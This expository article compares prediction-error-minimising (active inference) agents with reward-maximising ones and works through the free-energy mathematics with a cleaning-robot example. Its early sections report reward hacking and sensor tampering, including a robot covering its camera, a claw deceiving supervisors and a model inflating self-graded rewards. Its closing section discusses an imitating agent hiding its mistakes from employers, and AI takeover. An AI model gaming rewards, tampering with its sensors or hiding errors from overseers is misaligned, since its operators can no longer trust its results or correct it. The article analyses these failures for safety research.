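# Prediction-error minimisation as an alternative to reward maximisation in artificial agents

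## Reward hacking and the several meanings of prediction error

Most artificial agents learn by maximising a numerical score. Some philosophers and AI researchers propose building agents that instead reduce the gap between what they predict and what they observe. They hope such an agent could not cheat to get a higher score, because it would have no score to maximise.

The idea comes from neuroscience. Predictive processing is a family of theories on which the brain works chiefly by predicting its inputs and reducing the errors. Active inference, developed by Karl Friston and colleagues, extends this to the choice of actions. Wen (2025) argues in *The Missing Reward* that active inference could let AI agents learn from experience without a continuous supply of rewards from humans. The philosopher William Ratoff had earlier argued for a bolder claim in *Can the predictive processing model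 of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (2021), that agents with a predictive processing architecture would come to share human moral motives, whatever motives they started with. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introductory survey for mathematicians, presents two views of what an agent is, a utility maximiser and an "active predictor".

The phrase "prediction error" causes trouble from the start, though, because reward-maximising systems run on a prediction error too.

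### Training on a reward, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is the dominant method for training artificial agents to act. At each time step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard learner as optimising the expected sum of these rewards.

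Chess is the tidy case. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. The designer need not mention queens or pawns, because the learner can work out their worth from the results of games. A common way to do this is to keep an estimate of each position's value, meaning the total reward that should follow from it. Suppose the estimate for the current position is 0.5 and the estimate one move later is 0.8, with no reward in between. The difference of +0.3 is a reward prediction error. In symbols it is

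$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the estimated values before and after the move, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards (1 in this example). The learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one, say from 0.5 to 0.53, and makes the move a little more likely next time. Over many games the value of a win seeps back to the moves that led to it.

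Outside games, designers usually have to reward something measurable that stands in for what they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the danger with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes to clean up. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The robot's sensors are working correctly in this example, since the messes are real and the robot does clean them.

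If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera. This is sensor tampering, which means altering one's own inputs to satisfy the objective without changing the world. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar case that happened in practice. A robot claw that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that human supervisors thought it had succeeded.

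Sensor tampering is also called wireheading, the delusion box problem and RF-input tampering (RF for "reward function"), among other names, though these terms do not cover exactly the same cases. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat it as a subset of reward hacking that requires a design in which the agent cannot control the measurement, rather than just a better-written reward. In a simple demonstration, they used a small language model's own grades for its summaries as its reward, and the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The difference in remedies matters for the prediction-error proposal because removing the reward still leaves sensors that the agent could tamper with.

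Designers have little room for error when they write rewards, as an example from Van Roy shows. An agent moves between an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount, say 20. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state and must wait there for a long time, say a hundred steps. To encourage progress, the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 instead of −1 for standing on the stepping stone. The agent's best plan is now to stay there forever, because that earns 1 per step, while repeatedly going on to the goal earns about 0.2 per step. By the designer's true values, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. The designer made a small and natural mistake by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were valuable in itself.

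### From Helmholtz to Friston

Prediction-error minimisation has roots in the work of Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, who wrote in 1867 that people perceive only the excitation of their own nerves, never outer objects themselves. He argued that they unconsciously infer the objects from these effects. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, quote the passage as a precursor of predictive processing. They explain that the inference is hard because many different causes can have the same effect on the senses, so the effect alone doesn't identify its cause. It is easier to guess a cause, predict its effect on the senses, compare the prediction with the actual effect, and revise the guess. Their example is a teacher who finds an anonymous note in blue ink and has each suspect write out the same message until the ink matches.

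In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a model of the visual cortex in which each layer sends the layer below a prediction of that layer's activity. The layer below sends back only the error, which is the difference between that prediction and its actual activity. After training on natural images, some of the network's error units responded strongly to a short bar and weakly to a long one, as physiologists had recorded in real visual neurons. Rao and Ballard argued that long edges are common in natural scenes, so the higher layer predicts them well and little error remains.

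Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, generalised the approach during the 2000s into the free energy principle, according to which living things persist by keeping a computable upper bound on the improbability of their sensations low. He and his colleagues developed active inference from that principle by including actions in the inference. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) traces this development from Helmholtz onwards.

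Philosophers then took up the theory, above all Jakob Hohwy in *The Predictive Mind* (2013) and Andy Clark in a 2013 article and a 2016 book. They disagree about how cut off the mind is from the world. Hohwy holds that the brain has only its sensory evidence and must infer everything beyond it. Clark disputes this, and Wiese and Metzinger list it among the contested parts of the theory. The dispute matters in practice because an agent in the position Hohwy describes can tell a clean room from a covered lens only if its model tracks what the agent did to the lens.

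Researchers have never settled on names for theories of prediction-error minimisation. Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, notes that people also call predictive processing "hierarchical predictive coding" and "active inference", while Wiese and Metzinger treat predictive coding as one part of a larger theory. Much of the confusion goes away if predictive coding means only the scheme in which layers pass predictions down and errors up, predictive processing means the theory of the brain, and active inference means Friston's account of action.

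### Two ways to remove an error

Clark gives the example of predicting that he is seeing his cat when his visual input doesn't match. He can remove the error by changing his model to fit the input (this is the computer screen), which is perception, or learning if the change lasts. He can also remove it through action, by turning his head to where the cat is sitting on the desk so that the input fits the model.

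If revising a prediction were always as easy as acting, an agent would have no reason to act, so some predictions have to resist revision. Take someone who predicts that a room is at 21 degrees but reads 17 on the thermometer. They could revise the prediction and learn that the room is cold. If the prediction is fixed, they light the fire instead, and the prediction serves as a goal. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) includes this idea in its description of the theory. A reinforcement learner maximises cumulative reward, whereas an active-inference agent acts to maximise the evidence for a *biased* model, one that already favours the outcomes the agent is supposed to bring about.

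But the person in the cold room could also hold a lit match under the thermometer until the reading climbs to 21 and the error disappears. Clark describes action as altering the sensory signal to fit the prediction, and the match does that. The basic statement of the theory therefore doesn't rule out sensor tampering. Anything that does rule it out must come from the details of what the agent's model contains and which of its predictions are hard to revise.

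### Generative models, surprise and KL divergence

The model here is a generative model, an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world change and produce observations. For example, a small one might assign a probability of 0.3 to rain overnight, and a probability of 0.9 to a wet pavement in the morning if it rained and 0.1 if it did not. The overall probability of a wet pavement is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

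Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation. For the wet pavement it is −ln 0.34, or about 1.08; for a dry one it is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero. Surprise depends on the model as well as the observation. The same wet pavement has a surprise of only about 0.15 for someone who heard a storm in the night and so gives rain a probability of 0.95. Clark and others prefer the word "surprisal" because the quantity is not a feeling.

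KL divergence is a measure, never negative, of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Seeing the wet pavement raises the agent's probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.794. The divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.794 × ln(0.794/0.3) + 0.206 × ln(0.206/0.7), about 0.52. It would be zero if the observation had left the agent's belief unchanged. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.56, so the order matters.

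### Four things called prediction error

The proposal is about *sensory* prediction error, the difference between what an agent's model predicts it will observe and what it observes. In the cold room, this error is 4 degrees. Its weight depends on how reliable the thermometer is under the model. If the model represents readings as normally distributed around the true temperature, the surprise is the squared error divided by twice the variance, plus a term that does not depend on the error. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, the 4-degree error contributes 8. With a standard deviation of 4 degrees, it contributes 0.5. Precision, the inverse of the variance, has a large role in predictive-processing theories because an error with very low precision has almost no effect on what the agent does next.

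*Reward* prediction error is the difference between expected and received reward. It was the +0.3 in the chess example, and neuroscientists connect it with dopamine. Reward-maximising systems learn from this signal, so evidence that the brain computes it does not support agents without rewards. A reinforcement learner corrects its value estimates until the errors shrink, but it chooses actions to gain reward, not to reduce the errors. A positive error makes the action that led to it more likely. An agent that acted to minimise reward prediction errors would accept a loss as long as it was predictable.

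The *next-token loss* of a language model is a surprise in the sense defined above. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. Clark cites this kind of training, in much smaller networks, as evidence that a system can learn a good deal of grammar just by trying to predict the next word. An active inference agent can reduce error by changing its model or by acting on the world, but during this training a language model can change only its own parameters, not the text. Developers then usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*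 (2026) attributes the cheating seen in language models to this later optimisation against imperfect evaluators.

Finally, in *predictive coding*, each error is the difference between the activity of one layer of a network and the prediction it receives from the layer above. Only at the lowest layer is the prediction compared with sensory input. The network uses these errors to adjust its activity and connections, but they do not specify its purpose.

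### Objective and learning rule

A good part of the later dispute depends on the difference between an objective and a learning rule. An objective is the quantity to be made small or large, and a learning rule is a procedure for changing the system to achieve that. Someone fitting a straight line to a scatter of points may take the sum of the squared gaps as the objective. They can solve a pair of equations, or start with any line and adjust it a little at a time, and both methods lead to the same line. If they keep the gradual adjustment but change the objective, for instance to the sum of the unsquared gaps, they can get a different line.

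Both kinds of swap occur in AI. Language models learn to predict text by backpropagation, the standard rule, which works out each connection's share of the error by passing derivatives back from the output. There the objective is prediction and the rule is not predictive coding. Ororbia and Mali, in *Backprop-Free Reinforcement Learning with Active Neural Generative Coding*, did the reverse. Their agent learns without backpropagation, by a method related to predictive coding, and what it learns from is sparse rewards. For an agent with prediction as the objective one can look at *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026), whose agent receives no external reward and learns solely from its one-step prediction error. (The reason was methodological: rewards would have made it hard to tell the agent's own dynamics from the demands of a task.)

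Evidence for predictive coding is therefore not evidence against reward maximisation. A brain could pass errors up its layers exactly as Rao and Ballard described and still choose its actions to obtain rewards such as food.

Active inference has its own objective, but an agent can use the theory's other parts without it. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) separated the theory's accounts of inference and action selection from each other and from that objective, and found that other motivations could replace it. Minimising surprise and maximising reward are also not sharply distinct. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats low surprise as an internal reward, so an agent that minimises surprise maximises that reward. Conversely, *Active inference* (2019), which compares the theory with reinforcement learning, describes reward as just one kind of outcome that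 an agent may prefer.

In *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), Beren Millidge, who has worked on active inference, uses the distinction to argue against Ratoff. In predictive processing, an agent minimises errors, but Millidge points out that the theory does not specify what the errors are between. If they are between sensations and predicted sensations, the agent is just fitting its data, and Millidge thinks it would probably be safe if the data were ordinary human behaviour. If they are between the present state of the world and a desired state that a designer has written in, the agent can pursue any goal, and the designer must still choose the goal correctly. For example, if the cleaning robot's desired state is "no mess in view", covering the camera removes the error just as sweeping the floor does, unless something else in the robot's model counts against it.

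## How a prediction-error agent perceives, learns and acts

An active-inference agent repeats a short cycle. It predicts where each available plan would lead, scores the plans, takes the first step of a good one, reads its sensors and revises its beliefs, which are probability distributions over states of the world. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, point out that such an agent acts on what its beliefs lead it to expect, and that sensor readings affect its actions only by correcting those beliefs.

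The cleaning robot is simple enough for a reader to work through the whole cycle by hand. The floor is either clean or dirty, and at each step the robot can scrub or wait. It observes the floor only through a camera that outputs "clean" or "dirty" and is right 90% of the time. All logarithms below are natural.

### The four parts of the model

When the numbers of states and readings are finite and time moves in steps, the agent needs four components, which researchers usually label with letters.

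| Part | What it specifies | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| A, observation model | The probability of each reading in each state | The reading is right with probability 0.9 |
| B, transition model | How each action changes the state | Scrubbing cleans a dirty floor with probability 0.8 and leaves a clean one clean; waiting changes nothing |
| C, prior preferences | How often each reading should occur | "Clean" 0.95, "dirty" 0.05 |
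| D, initial beliefs | What the agent believes before its first reading | Clean 0.5, dirty 0.5 |

A, B and D make up the generative model. C is also a probability distribution, so it is easy to mistake for another prediction. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues argue that C must be kept separate from the generative model, because the model already implies a probability for every reading. At the start, the robot's model gives "clean" a probability of 0.5, while C gives it 0.95. Many papers write both as $P(o)$, which Champion and colleagues think has caused confusion, so they call C a target distribution instead.

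### Perception

Suppose the camera's first reading is "clean". That reading had a probability of 0.9 if the floor was clean and 0.1 if it was dirty. Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each probability by its initial belief of 0.5, which gives 0.45 and 0.05. It then divides each result by their sum, 0.5, and its belief that the floor is clean rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

With two possible states the sum is trivial. In larger models it is often impossible. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a model with 80 unknown quantities that can each take ten values, where the total in Bayes' rule has $10^{80}$ terms. The usual way round this is to start with a guess $q(s)$ about the state and improve it by lowering a quantity that one can compute, the variational free energy:

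$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{P(o,s)} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\,]}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln P(o\mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

Complexity is how far the new belief has moved from the old one. Accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the reading, and it is never above zero here because it is an average of logarithms of probabilities. For the "clean" reading, different beliefs that the floor is clean give these values:

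| Belief that the floor is clean | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −1.204 | 1.204 |
| 0.70 | 0.082 | −0.765 | 0.847 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | −0.325 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | −0.127 | 0.764 |

If the robot keeps its old belief, complexity is zero but that belief explains the reading poorly. A belief of 0.99 explains the reading better than 0.9 does, but it is further from the old belief than one reading from an imperfect camera can justify. The minimum is at 0.9, the same value that Bayes' rule gave.

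The minimum free energy, 0.693, equals the surprise of the reading, −ln 0.5. The two are always equal, because free energy is the surprise plus the KL divergence of $q$ from the correct Bayesian belief, and this divergence is zero when $q$ matches that belief. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. At the 50/50 belief, the gap between them was 0.511. Better inference can close the gap but can't reduce the surprise, which is fixed by the model and the reading.

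De Vries argues that engineers should treat free energy as more than a bound on surprise. The gap between the two measures how much an agent loses through imperfect inference, so a cruder model with good inference can have a lower free energy than a better model with bad inference.

### Why variational free energy cannot rank plans

The formula for $F$ contains $o$, a reading that the robot has already received, so it cannot be applied directly to future readings. The robot can predict the possible readings under each plan and average over them, but averaging alone gives the wrong answer.

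Suppose the robot has watched someone spill coffee and is certain that the floor is dirty. If it waits, its next reading will be "dirty" with probability 0.9. If it scrubs, the floor will be clean with probability 0.8, and the reading will be "clean" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The average surprise of the next reading, under the robot's own predictions, is 0.325 for waiting and 0.573 for scrubbing. A robot that only minimised this average would wait, because a floor that stays dirty is easier to predict than one that might become clean. This is a small case of the dark-room problem, the objection that an agent that only avoids surprise should seek a place where nothing happens.

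This is why the calculation has to include the preferences. If the robot measures surprise by C instead of by its own predictions, a "clean" reading has a surprise of −ln 0.95, or 0.051, and a "dirty" one has a surprise of −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The average surprise is now 0.817 for scrubbing and 2.701 for waiting, so the robot scrubs. It still predicts the readings with A and B, and uses C only to measure how surprising they are.

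An agent sometimes needs to gather information before acting, so active inference adds a reward for expected learning. The resulting score is called the expected free energy.

### Scoring a plan

One way to write the expected free energy $G$ of a plan $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\,]}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

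Risk is the divergence of the predicted readings from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty, or entropy $H$, that would remain about the reading even if the agent knew the state. For this camera, ambiguity is 0.325 whatever the robot does, because the camera is equally reliable on clean and dirty floors.

The same quantity can also be written as

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\,]\big]}_{\text{information gain}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln C(o)]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}.$$

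Information gain is the expected change in the agent's beliefs from making the observation. Pragmatic value is the average logarithm of the preferred probabilities, which is the negative of the 0.817 or 2.701 above. To get from one form to the other, we can write the risk as the average of $\ln q(o\mid\pi)$ minus the average of $\ln C(o)$. The average of $\ln q(o\mid\pi)$ is minus the total uncertainty about the reading. Adding the ambiguity, which is the part of that uncertainty due to the camera's errors, leaves minus the part due to not knowing the floor. The part due to not knowing the floor equals the information gain, because it is the only part a reading can remove.

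For the floor with spilled coffee on it, the numbers are:

| | Scrub | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of "clean" | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Risk | 0.244 | 2.376 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Information gain | 0.248 | 0 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.817 | −2.701 |
| Expected free energy | 0.569 | 2.701 |

Lower scores are better, so the robot should scrub, which scores about 0.57, rather than wait, which scores 2.70. Waiting has no information gain because the robot already knows that the floor is dirty and would still know it afterwards.

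The scores depend on the robot's beliefs as well as its preferences. After the "clean" reading in the perception example, when the robot was 90% sure that the floor was clean, scrubbing would have scored 0.36 and waiting 0.43. These scores are so close that even a small penalty for using the brush would have made waiting the better choice.

Information gain matters most when the robot could easily find something out. Suppose the robot is 50/50 on whether the floor is clean, in a dark room where its camera is right only 60% of the time, and switching on a lamp restores the usual 90%. The lamp doesn't change the floor, and "clean" is an equally likely reading with or without it, so the pragmatic value is the same. But the expected information gain is 0.368 with the lamp on and 0.020 with it off. Turning on the lamp therefore scores 1.16 and leaving it off scores 1.50, so the robot turns it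 on. In the other form of the equation, the same preference comes from ambiguity, which is 0.325 with the lamp on and 0.673 with it off.

### From scores to actions

The agent turns its scores into probabilities, usually by making the probability of each plan proportional to $e^{-G}$. In the coffee case, scrubbing gets a probability of 0.89 and waiting 0.11. The agent can then take the most probable action or draw one at random. De Vries adds two more terms to the exponent, one for habits that favour certain plans whatever their results and one for a complexity penalty on plans that depend on departing from the model's learned predictions.

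Planning further ahead is difficult in practice because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. An agent that chooses between two actions at each step has 1,024 possible plans over ten steps and more than a million over twenty. Champion and colleagues describe tree searches that examine only the promising ones.

Scoring whole sequences of actions has a subtler problem. A robot that must choose between "look, then scrub" and "look, then wait" cannot represent "look, then scrub if it is dirty", so it undervalues looking. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) compared a standard planner that scored fixed sequences with planners that allowed for their own later reactions. The test was a maze with unreliable movement, where one location revealed the position of the goal. The standard planner visited that location in 66%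 of 200 episodes, while the others visited it in every episode.

The balance between looking and working also depends on how sharply the preferences differ. *Active inference* lists as an advantage that the agent needs no separate setting to weigh exploration against reward, though it acknowledges that the precision of the agent's various prior distributions plays a similar role. In the robot, C plays that role. With "clean" at 0.95, scrubbing the coffee beats waiting by 2.13. If the designer lowers it to 0.6, the margin shrinks to 0.51 while the information gains stay the same, so the choice of C also affects how curious the robot will be.

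### Learning

So far the robot's model has included the 80% success rate of scrubbing, but the robot could learn this rate from experience by counting successes and failures. If it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, written (1,1), its initial estimate is 1/2. Suppose it then scrubs ten dirty floors and eight come clean. The counts become (9,3), and the new estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. De Vries applies the same rule to a coin. Starting from counts of (8,13), four heads in seven tosses give an estimate of 12/28, or about 0.43. Larger initial counts make the estimate change more slowly, because each new observation is a smaller share of the total.

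The calculation assumes that the robot can tell which scrubs worked, but in practice it has only its camera. If it scrubs a floor that was certainly dirty and the camera then reads "clean", it should assign a probability of 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, to the scrub having succeeded. A common approximation is to add 0.97 to the count of successes and 0.03 to the count of failures.

Learning changes what the robot does by changing its predictions. Scrubbing the coffee scores 1.16 when the robot's estimate is 1/2. When the estimate is 9/12, scrubbing scores 0.65, close to the 0.57 it scores with the true figure.

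Nuijten and colleagues include a further term in $G$, called novelty, for this kind of learning. It favours plans whose outcomes should teach the agent about the fixed quantities in its model, such as how well scrubbing works, rather than about the present state of the floor. If the robot could see directly whether a scrub had worked, one scrub would have an expected novelty of 0.193 with counts of (1,1) and 0.039 with counts of (9,3). The robot's incentive to experiment therefore fades as it learns how well scrubbing works.

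### Where the preferences come from

None of these updates used or changed C. The robot can see a hundred "dirty" readings in a row, conclude that the building is filthy and lower its estimate of how well its scrubbing works, and C will still give "clean" a probability of 0.95. Like the fixed prediction of 21 degrees in the cold room, C can serve as a goal only because the readings do not revise it. C is therefore an instruction in the form of a prediction, and in the basic agent the designer sets it.

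The designer may derive the robot's preferences from something like a reward. *Active inference* converts a list of utilities into preferences by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one, so a designer who rated "clean" 2.94 above "dirty" would get the robot's 0.95 and 0.05. *Active inference* also suggests that writing preferences avoids the difficulty of crafting a reward function. For the robot, at least, the two seem about equally difficult, because the designer must still choose the right goal, as Millidge pointed out in arguing against Ratoff.

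Agents can also learn their preferences, by a separate process from the one that updates A and B. In *Active inference*, the agent learns a distribution over the outcomes it tends to reach and comes to prefer those outcomes. *Active inference* presents this as useful when a designer has only vague preferences or none, and describes the result as an agent settling into its niche. It also acknowledges that the niche may look perverse to anyone thinking in terms of reward, and may even minimise reward. For example, a cleaning robot might begin with counts of (1,1) for "clean" and "dirty" and spend its first twenty readings in a workshop where eighteen are "dirty". If it learned preferences by counting, it would prefer "dirty" with a probability of 19/22, or 0.86. The designer would not need to write a goal, but the robot's early surroundings would set its preferences instead.

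Designers also have to choose what the preferences are about. The robot's C concerns readings, whereas Nuijten and colleagues define preferences over states, which here would mean preferring a clean floor. This choice affects whether the robot gains by covering its camera. Champion and colleagues, who consider the mathematics rather than tampering, find preferences over states safer in one respect, because any such preferences are consistent with the model. But when a neural network learns its internal states from data, designers may not know which one represents a clean floor, so preferences over readings are the practical option.

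### The dispute over expected free energy

Supporters often present active inference as a single principle from which perception, action and curiosity all follow. Variational free energy has a standard derivation as a bound on surprise, but researchers have disputed since at least 2020 whether expected free energy follows from the same principle.

The usual argument starts from the idea that agents minimise free energy. Such an agent must have some expectation about its own future plans, and the only consistent one is that it will choose plans that minimise free energy in the future. Since it doesn't know what it will observe, it must minimise the expected amount. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that $G$ is not the expected amount of free energy. They carried the variational formula into the future with as few changes as possible and called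 the result the free energy of the future:

$$\mathrm{FEF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s\mid o) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s\mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big].$$

Here $\tilde p$ is a version of the generative model biased towards the preferences. The only difference between the formulas is that the first uses the agent's belief after the reading and the second uses its belief before the reading. Their values differ by exactly the information gain, so $G$ is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. For scrubbing the coffee, $G$ is 0.817 − 0.248 = 0.569.

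Variational and expected free energy give a change of belief opposite signs. When the robot moved from 50/50 to 0.9 after its first reading, the change of belief added 0.368 to its variational free energy. When a robot at 50/50 considers taking such a reading, the expected change of belief subtracts the same 0.368 from its expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues conclude that simply extending free energy into the future discourages exploration, and that the curiosity in active inference is built into the definition of expected free energy.

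Whether the free energy of the future discourages gathering information depends on how the designer builds the biased model. If the preferences apply directly to the readings, as in the robot, the penalty for changing beliefs cancels out, and gaining information neither raises nor lowers the free energy of the future. If the preferences instead bias the probability of each reading given each state, the penalty remains. Neither design makes the agent seek information for its own sake.

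They also make the technical objection that minimising expected free energy does not limit the expected surprise measured by the preferences, because expected free energy is usually already below that surprise, as 0.569 is below 0.817. The free energy of the future is never below the expected surprise, so minimising it does limit the surprise.

As a replacement they propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence of the agent's predicted future from its desired one. In the robot's case this equals the risk alone, 0.244 for scrubbing and 2.376 for waiting. It keeps the information gain but, unlike $G$, does not penalise ambiguity. Once a reading arrives it becomes ordinary variational free energy, so one objective serves for both perceiving and planning. They argue only that the principle does not single out $G$, not that anyone should stop using it, and they leave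 open whether the older continuous-time version of the theory might supply a better derivation.

Champion and colleagues asked whether one definition could yield all four formulas for $G$ in use: risk over readings plus ambiguity, information gain with pragmatic value, risk over *states* plus ambiguity, and a version made of an entropy and an expected energy. Starting from risk over readings, they could recover all four, because the information-gain version is equal to it and the other two are upper bounds on it. But they know of no rigorous justification for starting there. Starting from risk over states does have a justification in the literature, based on the assumption that an agent aims to reach its preferred states, but only the entropy version follows from that starting point.

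Recovering all four formulas also restricts what the agent may prefer, because its preferences over readings must then follow from its preferences over states. If the robot's designer wanted a clean floor with probability $p$, the camera would read "clean" with probability 0.9$p$ + 0.1(1 − $p$). For this to equal 0.95, $p$ would have to be 1.0625, which is not a valid probability. Champion and colleagues' own example is even further out of range, with preferred probabilities of 2 for one state and −1 for the other. The formulas therefore cannot be used interchangeably, but the scores of 0.57 and 2.70 still hold because the robot there has preferences over readings alone.

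Some proponents base their case on physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) presents expected free energy as a nearly universal objective for systems that select their own paths, and notes that its terms also appear in the theory of optimal experiments and in control theory. According to Champion and colleagues, the four formulas agree under the physical argument when random fluctuations are negligible. In a discrete model, this condition means that every state must produce its own distinct reading without error. Most sensors, such as a camera that is wrong 10% of the time, don't meet it.

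### Deriving the score from variational inference

More recent work keeps variational free energy unchanged and changes the model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) stated the result as an "Expected Free Energy theorem", and Nuijten and colleagues gave a later version under the same title. They multiply the generative model by the preferences and by extra factors they call epistemic priors. One favours plans whose resulting states are uncertain, another favours states that give clear readings, and a third favours observations that would teach the agent about its model. With these priors, minimising variational free energy over plans produces $G$ plus the complexity cost. De Vries concludes that choosing plans by expected free energy requires only standard inference in a suitable model, not a new principle.

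The algebra is sound, but the result depends on which factors count as "suitable". The factor for plans is $e^{H[q(s\mid\pi)]}$, which favours plans whose results are less certain. It makes scrubbing the coffee about 1.65 times as probable as waiting before the agent has considered its preferences. The factor contains $q$, the belief that the inference is supposed to produce, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed beforehand. The authors chose these factors because they yield the terms of $G$. Millidge and colleagues' finding that someone has to put the curiosity in therefore still holds, although it now goes into the model instead of the objective. De Vries also offers a deeper reason for the factors, arguing that large agents made of many smaller ones respond almost without randomness, so any uncertainty they have left is about the world. That argument needs its own assumptions about how the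 smaller agents combine.

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the construction to agents that are still learning their models, and adds another correction for planning. These corrections address a known fault in treating planning as inference. An agent that assumes it has reached its goal and works backwards to its actions will also infer that it was lucky. The robot would assume a "clean" reading, infer that its scrub had worked, and overrate plans that depend on luck.

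Nuijten and colleagues used a T-shaped maze to test what the extra factors contribute. A reward lay in one of two arms, and a cue in another location revealed which. Over 200 episodes, an agent that minimised variational free energy with preferences alone found the reward 48% of the time and never visited the cue. Correcting for over-optimism made little difference, as the agent found the reward 52% of the time and still never visited the cue. With the epistemic priors added, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in every episode, as did existing planners based on expected free energy. The epistemic priors made no difference to the success rate in a larger task, where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent came across the key and door as it moved around, and it succeeded 89% of the time with or without the priors, provided that it included the correction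 for over-optimism.

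## Philosophical arguments that such agents would be safer

In the basic agent, the designer sets the preferences C, so a badly chosen C gives the agent a bad goal. Some philosophers and researchers still expect agents that minimise prediction error to be safer than agents that maximise reward. Some think such an agent would pick up decent goals from the people it learns to predict, and others think an aversion to surprise would make it careful and easy to correct.

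### Acquiring morals by predicting people

Under many plans for keeping AI safe, developers would build only AI that shares human values. In *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, Ratoff worries that "bad actors" will ignore any such policy, and therefore looks for a reason why advanced AI would turn out well no matter who built it.

His argument has two steps. First, any future AI with general intelligence will have a predictive processing architecture, perhaps because people will choose to build it that way, because that is the easiest way, or because no other architecture can support general intelligence. Second, any AI with that architecture will come to share human moral motives, such as valuing humanity as an end and avoiding harm, whatever its initial motives. If both steps hold, future AI poses little threat.

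In his reply, Millidge explains how the second step is supposed to work. A predictive processing agent learns to predict its data and acts to keep its prediction errors small. If the data are records of human conduct, most of what it learns is fairly decent and almost none of it involves taking over the world, so its model would assign a takeover a very low probability. If that probability were one in a million, the surprise would be 13.8 nats, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary action with a probability of one half.

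Millidge largely accepts this reasoning for an agent of that kind. He adds that it has little to do with predictive processing, because any system that maximises the log-probability of recorded human behaviour would have the same tendency. He objects that such an agent would act like an average human, and there are already many average humans. People want advanced AI because it might do things that humans can't. To get those abilities, a developer has to give the agent a desired state, and that state can be anything.

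The two steps of the argument are therefore about different agents. The second step needs an agent that only imitates people. The reasons for expecting everyone to build predictive processing agents, such as the possibility that general intelligence requires them, are at most reasons to expect the general architecture, in which layers of a system reduce their prediction errors. An agent with that architecture can still have goals. Human brains, if they work this way, do more than imitate, since they also keep body temperature and blood sugar within limits. The bad actors who worried Ratoff could use the same architecture and choose the desired state themselves.

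The imitator may also be less safe than Millidge suggests. Suppose that 2% of the people in the records hid a mistake from their employer when they had the chance. An agent that reproduced human conduct exactly would hide 2% of its mistakes, or 20,000 in every million. A designer could prevent this by making the agent always take the most common action, but then it would never do anything that only unusually brave people do. The records also come from people with ordinary powers. Hardly any of them could copy themselves or read every email in a company, so an agent with those abilities would have to extrapolate from the behaviour of people who lacked them.

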